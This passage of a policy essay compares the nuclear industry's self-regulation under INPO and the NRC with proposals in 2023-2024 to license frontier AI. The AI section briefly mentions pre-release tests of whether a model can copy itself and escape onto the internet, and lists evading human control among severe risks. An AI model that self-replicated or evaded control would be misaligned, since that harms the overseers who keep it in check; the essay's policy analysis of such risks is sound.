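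The chemical industry later replaced the program's old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King went on to argue, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or "the threat of governmental regulation". Neither kind of pressure requires a license, and only the threat of regulation requires the state.

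### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies that promise to regulate themselves go on to improve their compliance. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely or if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

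This combination is closer to Rees's explanation than to the strong version of the license thesis. Companies that already behave fairly well respond to attention, and open threats may even make their promises less sincere. The worst performers need more than attention, and PECo, which ran Peach Bottom, looks like one of them.

The threat of losing a reactor license differs from the threats that seemed to weaken promises, because it applies to every plant all the time and the NRC seldom needs to mention it. The study also covered air pollution enforcement in general, so its results cannot show how much the power to close a plant adds.

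### Fifty-one long reactor outages

Lochbaum's 2006 study is the largest collection of cases for reactors themselves. He counted 51 outages of at least a year between 1966 and 2005, at 41 of the 130 power reactors the government had licensed. Four followed accidents that damaged the plant, and 11 were for repairing or replacing a major component. In the other 36, the owner had to correct problems that had built up across the plant until it was no longer safe enough to run.

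He put the lost revenue at nearly $82 billion in 2005 dollars over almost 135 reactor-years, or about $1.7 million for each day a reactor was idle. The average outage lasted more than two and a half years. At those figures, a utility should have paid for a $60 million repair if it would have eliminated a 4 percent chance of such an outage. Many utilities had long outages despite this strong financial reason to avoid them.

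Lochbaum did not count how many of the outages the NRC ordered. At least five involved a shutdown order. The outages at Peach Bottom's two reactors began with a 1987 order. Three other reactors were already idle when the NRC ordered their owners to keep them shut: Surry 2 and Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 1979, and San Onofre 1 in 1982. Three Mile Island Alert overlooked the 1979 orders when it called Peach Bottom the "first and only" time the NRC ordered a plant to shut down.

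Counting orders understates the NRC's influence, because owners also shut down reactors without being ordered to. In 1985 the NRC told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) that its Sequoyah plant would be among the first audited under a new rule on safety equipment. TVA hired a company to check the plant beforehand, and the results were so bad that TVA shut down both reactors. At the Cook plant in Michigan, an NRC inspection prompted the owner to shut down both reactors in 1997.

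An industry official quoted by Nuclear Notes (2006), a blog, replied to Lochbaum that many of the shutdowns were self-imposed and proved that the industry runs reactors only when it believes they are safe. The Sequoyah case partly supports the official's claim, but it also shows how hard it is to tell a voluntary shutdown from one prompted by the NRC's attention.

The official also dismissed much of the data as ancient, saying a number of the events were from the 1960s, but only one of the 51 outages began in that decade. Critics had a better case against the study's claim that long outages showed "no signs of stopping", which Atomic Insights' *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"* called the study's most glaring error. Of the 51 outages, 19 began between 1976 and 1985, 19 between 1986 and 1995, and nine between 1996 and 2005. Only one began after 1997.

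Lochbaum (2008) used the outages to argue that INPO's enforcement "has failed repeatedly". INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO could make its members comply, they would correct the decline before the NRC had reason to act. He listed eight plants where they had not done so, including Cook, Salem in New Jersey and Palo Verde in Arizona.

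The dates support him, since 34 of the 36 outages needed to restore safety began after utilities founded INPO. But a plant that INPO helped in time to avoid an outage would not appear among the 51 outages, so they can't be used to measure how often INPO succeeded.

The same outages are evidence against the effectiveness of the license threat, because every one of these utilities could have lost the use of its license and still did not fix its plants in time. Many executives may have thought the NRC would not notice. According to Lochbaum, the agency's assessments had been favorable until the outage began in most of the 36 cases. Before the outage at Cook, NRC inspectors had recorded less than one violation every two weeks. In the first months of the outage they recorded almost one every other day, although most of the faults had existed for years.

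In 2001, the NRC gave the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio high marks for finding and fixing problems. Less than a year later, workers discovered severe damage to the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. At Millstone in Connecticut, the NRC saw warning signs as early as the 1980s but did little until an engineer and a nonprofit group made the plant's unsafe practices public.

The NRC sometimes let a plant run with faults it knew about. It kept the Salem reactors shut in the mid-1990s until it was satisfied that the owner had corrected 43 technical problems. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, including two for nearly seven years.

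The NRC's attention could have a large effect. In January 1997 the agency put Crystal River 3 in Florida, which had been shut down since September 1996, on its list of troubled plants. Over the next two months, workers found dozens of safety problems, most of which had been there since the reactor started up 20 years earlier. Lochbaum thought the problems had been missed because workers who believe a plant is good tend not to find its faults. Workers may also have found more because the owner now needed to convince the NRC.

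### Better plants through better incentives

The economists Taylor and Wolak give the license a much smaller role in explaining the rise in reactors' output since the 1970s. They credit INPO and the NRC with standardizing how utilities ran their plants, but they also credit three changes in the business itself.

The number of companies operating the country's reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, as experienced operators took over plants from utilities that had only one or two. State regulators also began to reward output. From 1988, for example, California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running cost, so the owner earned more when the reactors ran more. In other states, owners began selling power in competitive wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak cite several studies, including F. Zhang (2007), that found further increases in output at reactors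 selling into such markets.

These incentives operate every day, even when the NRC is not considering closing a plant. They are good evidence for the weaker version of the thesis wherever the same repair makes a plant both safer and more productive. They cannot explain why a utility would pay for protection against a rare earthquake, because that protection adds nothing to output in an ordinary year.

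The improvement after the Three Mile Island accident is harder to assign to one cause. A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell significantly after the accident, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Both INPO and the NRC pressed the worst plants hardest, so either could have produced this pattern. It could also have arisen because those plants had the most room to improve.

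Electricity markets can also work against safety. During the summer of 2011, wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour above its running costs. Taylor and Wolak worried that the owner of an aging plant might keep it running through such a period when it should be shut down. A regulator with the power to close plants is therefore needed more when owners can earn these prices than when their income is the same every day.

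### Copying INPO for oil and finance

In its final report in January 2011, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended an industry safety institute to supplement government oversight and a new, more independent federal agency for offshore safety. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, had already favored this approach in 2010.

In August 2010, nuclear executives speaking to Claims Journal credited INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives, as Ellis did, and Claims Journal itself reported that this success did not come from federal authority. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Cook reactors and knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. He meant this as praise for INPO, but the coal units had neither INPO oversight nor an NRC license, and the Cook reactors had each been shut for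 about three years after the NRC's 1997 inspection. Any of these differences could explain why he followed Cook more closely.

Taylor and Wolak, writing for a Hoover Institution conference, asked whether banks could use a self-regulator like INPO. They thought nuclear utilities had an unusual reason to police each other, because the country could replace nuclear power with other sources if an accident turned people against it. Banks had less to fear because governments regard the financial system as essential, which also makes it harder for a regulator to threaten a large bank convincingly.

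They concluded only that the feasibility of a financial INPO deserved further research, and did not say whether it would need a strong regulator to succeed. Their account of Peach Bottom overstates INPO's power. It describes how an industry panel's criticism led to the departure of the company's top managers but omits the NRC's shutdown order.

Their account of the 2008 financial crisis is evidence against the effect of the license threat. Banks also need government permission to operate, and federal and state agencies already supervised the firms that failed. When Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object but did not use it.

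## 2025 and 2026: a contested NRC, and reactor startups that have not joined INPO

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders meant to expand nuclear power. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and directed it to rewrite its rules. Congress had already pushed the agency in this direction with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, but the order went further and set deadlines.

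Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, summarized the order for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a nonprofit that wants a more efficient NRC. The order directs the agency to:

- revise all its regulations and guidance within 18 months;
- meet fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, enforced by limits on the fees it can collect;
- create a high-volume licensing process for advanced reactors, and a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy (DOE) or the Pentagon has already approved;
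- make its inspection program less burdensome;
- reorganize, and cut staff outside reactor licensing.

The deadlines are 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for a license renewal, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

### Faster decisions on new licenses

The NRC began more than 25 rulemakings to carry out the order. On October 22, 2026, it finalized a rule that lets companies applying for a commercial license reuse test data and analyses from DOE and Pentagon demonstration reactors. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, argued that this could bypass independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The NRC responded by adding language confirming that applicants must still meet the same safety standards.

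A week later the agency limited contested hearings on license applications to 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). A hearing will now start soon after the NRC accepts an opponent's objection, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. The test for accepting an objection stays the same.

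In November the NRC published a rule to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress established in 1957. The panel would lose its authority to recommend a new regulation and have the NRC respond within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

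The NRC proposed the biggest change in July. The 553-page proposal covers how companies site, license, build and operate reactors. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, said he hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The NRC's reviews were getting faster before most of these rules were final. It completed its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a reactor developer, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule.

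### Fewer hours of inspection

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved cuts to routine inspections at operating plants. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), these cuts, together with earlier efficiencies and proposed security changes, reduce inspection hours by 38 percent. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), instead puts the reductions at about 38 percent for safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections.

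The NRC required about 2,165 inspection hours a year at each site in 2000 and 2,012 before the cut. A 38 percent cut from 2,012 hours leaves about 1,250. Officials told CNN that the inspectors stationed at each plant, usually two, would stay (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*).

The commissioners kept a team inspection of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, something PECo had failed to do at Peach Bottom. The team will visit every three years, with two inspectors instead of four, and examine one area instead of four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that by 2028 utilities will take over running the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes.

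Nieh said in an NRC press release that the inspection changes reflected the industry's high level of safety. An NRC employee who spoke to CNN was less comfortable relying on the plants: "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The employee said some of these findings were significant for safety.

### The power to close a plant

The NRC still has the legal power to suspend or revoke a license, because that power comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which an executive order cannot amend. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the new hearing deadlines do not apply to enforcement cases, so they put no time limit on a hearing about a shutdown order.

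The industry has asked for changes that would affect this power more directly. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed ending the expiry dates on reactor licenses, through legislation where necessary. When a license has an expiry date, its owner has to apply for more time. If licenses never expired, the NRC would always have to act to stop a reactor. The institute also wanted the NRC to "streamline" its enforcement and investigation offices, which might mean removing duplication or conducting fewer investigations.

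The chance that the NRC will discover a problem has already changed. In the earlier example, the NRC had a 25 percent chance of discovering a problem and a 25 percent chance of then closing the plant, which would cost $1 million a day for 750 days. On those assumptions, the threat of closure justified a repair costing up to $47 million. If discovery became 38 percent less likely, the limit would fall to about $29 million. If the NRC also became half as likely to close the plant after discovering a problem, it would fall to about $15 million.

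The cut in hours probably reduces discovery by less than that, because the resident inspectors remain and the NRC says it is concentrating on the greatest risks. INPO might also tell the agency more than it used to. Most of the argument about the NRC's independence concerns its willingness to act, which is harder to estimate.

### Is the NRC still independent?

Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a private online roundtable on February 24, 2026, where former NRC commissioners and senior staff discussed the agency's independence. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, reported what participants said without naming them, so readers cannot tell how many shared each concern.

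In 2025 the Trump administration removed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and one participant said Hanson had been fired without cause. Another thought the remaining commissioners might now hesitate to resist the White House. The NRC's executive director for operations and its general counsel also left that year. Victor Stello ordered Peach Bottom to shut as executive director, so the loss of that official matters for enforcement as well as licensing.

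Participants also objected to a separate executive order that requires the NRC to send its regulations to the White House for review. They were unsure what would happen if the White House wanted a change that most commissioners opposed. The review covers regulations, not orders to close a particular plant, but commissioners who fear dismissal could be cautious about issuing either.

An administration official had told the NRC to "rubber-stamp" designs that DOE had already approved. The October 2026 rule does not go that far, since the NRC describes DOE's approval as "an additional means" of showing that a design is safe. But the rule cannot guarantee thorough reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

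One participant expected the public to stop seeing how commissioners vote. The commissioners' votes on the inspection cuts became public, including *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026), but those cuts were not a regulation, so the prediction could still prove right for regulations. Another participant saw no immediate danger to safety and worried more that today's decisions would cause trouble years later, when the people responsible had left government.

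The Nuclear Energy Institute wants to keep the NRC but make it faster. It argues that less paperwork and fewer unnecessary inspections would leave plants and the agency more time for serious risks. The argument could be right even though the institute's members would also save money. Nieh recalled that when he worked for the utility Southern Nuclear, it planned to spend nearly $1 million answering questions from NRC inspectors who had found no violation. He thought the money could have gone toward more reliable equipment.

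Longstreth and colleagues found similar complaints in the NRC's history. In a study that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported that the NRC had retaliated when they refused its requests. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The NRC introduced its present inspection system in 2000.

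That episode is some evidence that political pressure does not have to ruin a regulator. Only one of the 51 long reactor outages in Lochbaum's study began after 1997. But the NRC spent two years developing the system it introduced in 2000, and tried it at eight reactors first. It is now making many changes at once, with fewer experienced staff.

Longstreth and colleagues support much of the current reform but warn against overcorrection and want the NRC to remain "visibly independent". They also note how much the agency's relationship with the industry has changed. In 1989 Stello told the industry, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." In 2026 Rita Baranwal, an executive at the reactor startup Radiant, said working with the NRC "feels like a partnership". Trust can speed up a license review, but a utility that regards the NRC as a partner may find it harder to imagine the agency closing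 its plant.

### How the NRC and INPO now divide the work

On March 11, 2026, Nieh answered questions about the NRC's independence at its annual conference. He appeared with Maria Korsnick, who runs the Nuclear Energy Institute, and Robert Willard, a retired admiral who runs INPO. The transcript is the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Nieh said the NRC still met the international standard for independence because it was separate from DOE, which promotes nuclear power, and had the authority, resources and freedom to make decisions based on evidence. He described the administration's demand for more nuclear energy as "purpose" rather than pressure. Willard said INPO believed in "a strong, independent regulator", but he also said the NRC was moving in exactly the right direction.

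Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that because INPO aims for excellence, it had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did, while the plant still met every federal requirement. The NRC also relies on INPO for some oversight of training. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

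Korsnick argued that less NRC inspection would not mean less scrutiny, because plants also check themselves and each other. She said the industry considers whether to do more of its own assessments where the NRC or INPO looks less closely. Willard said INPO now shares much more of what it learns with the NRC than it did 13 years ago.

If INPO does share more, the NRC could learn about serious problems despite spending fewer hours in plants. But the agency would then depend more on information from a body that utilities fund. Peach Bottom shows the risk, because INPO did not discover the operators sleeping there.

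Nieh has a high opinion of INPO, where he once worked. He told E&E News that its reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's safety culture in defending the inspection cuts. That defense is stronger for existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, than for companies that have not joined.

### What the startups said about INPO

Another of Trump's May 2025 orders set a goal of having three new reactors sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. DOE authorized the reactors through a pilot program, so the companies did not have to wait for NRC licenses.

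In April 2026, E&E News asked the nine companies it counted in the program about INPO. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. The table compares the companies' answers with their progress. The dates come from East Idaho News' *INL, Idaho leaders and U.S. Energy Secretary launch 'golden age'* (2026), Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* and Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026).

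| Company | Position on INPO in April 2026 | First chain reaction in the pilot program |
|---|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier program | None by August 6 |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier program as early as 2026 | By August 6, 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics | Possible, but too early to commit fully | By July 4, 2026 |
| Deep Fission | Possible, no commitment | None by August 6 |
| Last Energy | Possible, no commitment | None by August 6 |
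| Radiant Industries | Replied without saying whether it would join | None by August 6 |
| Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether it would join | None by August 6 |
| Antares Nuclear | Did not reply | June 4, 2026 |
| Valar Atomics | Did not reply | June 18, 2026 |

Deployable Energy's reactor also reached a chain reaction by July 4. The company was not among the nine surveyed or on INPO's list of suppliers.

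None of the companies that answered refused to join. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said the company could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it better understood how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. He said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. A participant in a Columbia roundtable said many startups "disdained" INPO and were asking Idaho National Laboratory for advice instead. The participant objected that the laboratory does research and lacks INPO's experience evaluating commercial plants.

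The pilot companies also do not represent all reactor developers. INPO's supplier program had 11 companies, including newer ones such as TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and was talking to another five. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, said these groups included most of the leading companies in the new-reactor market.

### Why startups have less reason to join

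The pilot reactors run with DOE's permission and have no NRC license to suspend. DOE could presumably withdraw its permission, but Nieh called DOE the promoter of nuclear power. The NRC's threat should matter more once these companies apply for commercial licenses, since DOE's approval will not be enough for those.

Ashutdown also costs the owner of a small reactor less revenue. Aalo's planned reactors would each produce 10 megawatts, or $9,600 of electricity a day at the $40 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier. A 750-day shutdown would cost $7.2 million in sales, compared with $720 million for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A startup might worry more about losing its investors than its sales. But Longstreth and colleagues point out that a company that faces bankruptcy unless its demonstration succeeds has reason to take bigger risks. Because it might fail anyway, the threat of a later shutdown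 deters it less.

Fear of another company's accident helped bring utilities together in 1979, but it is probably also weaker among startups. They would suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, but most do not yet have a valuable operating plant to protect. Utilities do, so they may want the startups in INPO more than the startups want to join.

Embarrassment in front of other chief executives may also work less well on startups. Unlike most utilities in INPO's early years, startups compete for investors and customers, so they have more reason to hide their weaknesses from each other. INPO's experience is mainly with large conventional reactors, so its advice may seem less useful to a company building a small one.

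Some of these pressures could return. Insurers may expect startups to follow INPO's practices, as they expect utilities to. Startups that plan to operate their own plants will also need to train staff, and some are already asking INPO for help. Place expects more companies to work with INPO as they move from designs to construction.

### A possible test of the license threat

The startups' decisions fit the strong version of the license thesis fairly well. TerraPower and X-energy, which the Columbia participant described as happy with the NRC, are in INPO's program, while most of the companies that began with DOE are not. Aalo's answer suggests that it is waiting to see what the NRC requires before deciding about peer review.

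But this pattern doesn't show that the license is the cause, because the companies differ in many other ways. A more cautious company might be more likely to choose both the NRC and INPO. Insurance and the need for operating experience also become more important as a company gets closer to running a commercial plant. If the startups join INPO only when they apply for NRC licenses, that would support the strong version, whereas joining earlier because insurers or customers ask them to would support the weaker one.

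The existing plants may offer a better test, because their owners still belong to INPO while the NRC is changing. Some owners should begin to postpone expensive corrections that no federal rule requires if the strong version is right, while most should keep making them if the weaker version is right. The test is imperfect because INPO has changed its monitoring and rising electricity demand gives utilities another reason to keep plants reliable.

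No safety results are available for either test. By December 2026, the startups' first reactors had been running for at most six months. The inspection cuts were less than nine months old, and a serious problem at an existing plant could take years to develop.

Violation counts would be a poor measure of the results, because inspectors who spend fewer hours at a plant will probably find fewer violations. The NRC has also changed its criteria for deciding when a finding is more than minor, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). Unplanned shutdowns would be easier to compare, since they can happen whether or not an inspector is there. Records of how quickly plants correct INPO's findings would be even more useful, but INPO keeps its evaluations confidential.

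## 2023 and 2024: the Senate framework and the dispute over licensing AI

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, 2023).

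AI developers would then have had a license they could lose, much as reactor operators do. Over the next two years, senators and researchers tried to work out what such a license would cover, and critics argued that it would do more harm than good.

### What Altman proposed

Altman gave the fullest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing, Altman wanted:

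- a new agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can withdraw the license;
- safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for less, suggesting "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Through registration, a government learns who is building what, but registration doesn't by itself allow it to refuse permission. Congress could have followed the written proposal by requiring only registration, and the agency would have had no license to revoke.

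Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency. But he wanted one in place as companies approached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Two senators compared AI licensing to reactor licensing. Lindsey Graham said people can't decide one morning to build a nuclear plant, because the NRC has to license it. He wanted an AI agency that could revoke a license, and asked whether the prospect of being "taken out of business" would give a company an incentive to behave. Altman agreed. When Peter Welch made the same comparison later in the hearing, Altman called it "a great analogy". Graham's argument resembles the strong version of the license thesis, but he described a company responding directly to the government, without peer review in between.

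Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, preferred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. A developer would have to make a "safety case", explaining why a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument. Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall a product after release.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing agencies. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because a model that can write a joke can also help someone commit election fraud.

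### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In early September 2023 they released a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* through Blumenthal's office. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

The regime would cover companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It was broader than Altman's proposal, because a small company selling facial recognition software to the police might have needed a license even if its model was far less capable than GPT-4.

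To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs:

- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, which broadly means controls on how the company collects and uses data;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would also track technical progress and economic effects such as job losses, and its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators suggested considering whether state attorneys general should also be able to enforce the rules against companies. A company could then have faced enforcement even if the federal body was lenient.

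Besides requiring licenses, the framework would let the oversight body hold companies liable when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that a court would recognize. Injured people could also sue. Congress would make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

Another item was export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. The remaining items dealt with transparency and consumer protection. The oversight body would run a public database of AI models and significant incidents.

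### What the framework left open

The senators named GPT-4 but did not specify a threshold, or whether they would measure a model's abilities, the computing used to train it, or something else. They also did not say which activity a company would need permission for. Under a heading about licensing, they wrote that companies "should be required to register", without specifying whether an unlicensed company could train a model but not release it, or could do neither.

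The framework also set no standard for granting a license. It required a company to maintain a testing program but did not specify what results the tests had to show. On a literal reading, a developer could test a model thoroughly, find it dangerous and still meet the testing condition. The NRC's standard of "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection is vague, but it requires the agency to make a judgment about safety.

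The framework never mentions suspending or revoking a license. Because licenses would depend on "maintaining" the four programs, a company that abandoned one could presumably lose its license. But the framework has nothing comparable to the Atomic Energy Act's four grounds for revocation or its rules on notice and hearings. The senators also did not say whether the oversight body could stop a company immediately and hear its objections later, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

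It was also unclear whether the body would withdraw permission for a single model, leaving the developer free to sell its others, or suspend the developer's license and stop sales of them all. A company with ten models might accept the loss of one.

The framework was a single page and left much undecided. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cited news reports that it would become the basis of a bill, and wrote that appropriate licensing would require lawmakers to define its key elements. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, also called for specific criteria in the legislation, and argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that risk management could not be optional.

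### The case for asking permission first

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the most detailed early argument for licensing. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

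Their argument started from three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and has trouble detecting. Once many people use the model, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. And the model, or the knowledge needed to make one like it, can spread quickly.

A regulator that waits for something to go wrong may act too late. Anderljung and colleagues considered a supervisory authority that could fine companies, publicize their violations and, in very serious cases, exclude them from the market. Such an authority could stop a company, but it would mostly punish companies after they broke the rules. A license requires a company to show beforehand that it meets the rules.

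They distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. A deployment license would resemble drug approval, because the developer could not release the model widely until it met safety standards. It would not cover the risks of someone stealing the model before release, or of the developer using it internally or giving it to a smaller group of testers. A development license could require good security and a risk assessment before training began.

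Licensing research and development has precedents. Experimental aircraft need special certification before they can fly in the United States, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

The paper also sketched how a developer's risk assessment might determine what happens to a model. This comes closer than the Senate framework to a standard for granting a license:

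| Result of the assessment | Example from the paper | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can digest large amounts of scientific literature but has no new insights | Release with close monitoring and limits on who gets the model itself |
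| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

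Anderljung and colleagues did not want to license the AI models of 2023, which did not yet seem to them to have such severe capabilities. They said licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and only where other regulation seemed inadequate. Governments first needed better standards, better tests and more expert staff.

They also saw a role for self-regulation, including industry bodies that could assess whether companies met safety standards. They thought self-regulation would help build the expertise a regulator would later need but would not be enough by itself. The Senate framework would have supplied a backstop but had no such industry body comparable to INPO.

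Other prominent people supported licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime". It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later poll in which 70 percent did. The polls show that the idea was popular, but respondents did not have to decide what an applicant must prove.

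### How far AI resembles a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs more closely in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They studied "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and bases its permission at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly.

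One of several reasons Carpenter and Ezell identified is that the regulated product is hard to define. A drug company tests a particular compound at particular doses and then sells the same compound. An AI developer can keep training a model after its release, and other companies can adapt it or connect it to tools that let it take actions on a computer. The regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new license.

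Another reason is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people do not know the odds. Before approving a drug, a regulator can estimate how often a side effect occurs by counting cases in a trial. No trial can give a comparable estimate of how often a new AI model will help someone cause a disaster that has never happened.

The risks may also reach people who don't use the product, and many parties contribute to them. One company may train a model, another may build it into an application, and a customer may use the application to cause harm. Revoking the first company's license might do little about an application that the second already runs on its own computers.

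A reactor license avoids some of these problems because it covers a particular plant, which the NRC keeps inspecting. A developer's license could work similarly, with inspectors checking over time how the company trains, protects and monitors its models. Licensing developers would also suit peer review, since INPO evaluates how a company works. But neither inspection nor peer review would solve the problem of a model that has been copied.

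Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out licensing. They thought governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of the difficulties. *Certified Safe* (2024) tried to work out the practical details of a full approval scheme. It argued at the outset that nobody had yet set out such a scheme comprehensively and assessed whether it would work, even though senators and company executives had been calling for licenses for more than a year.

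### No accepted test of safety

A regulator needs a way to identify unsafe models before it can sensibly refuse to license them. Anderljung and colleagues admitted in 2023 that there was no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. In a survey they cite, 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, but agreeing on a passing score is much harder.

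A poor test can block many safe models even if it catches most dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator would stop 16 dangerous models and miss four. It would also refuse licenses to 98 safe models, about six for every dangerous one it caught. In practice, the regulator would not know any of these percentages.

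The best reply is that the power to refuse permission can lead to better tests. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak draw on the work of the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out, by requiring evidence before they could sell a drug. West and Kak think that AI companies lack a comparable motive because rich companies can budget for fines. Reactor operators could also budget for the NRC's fines.

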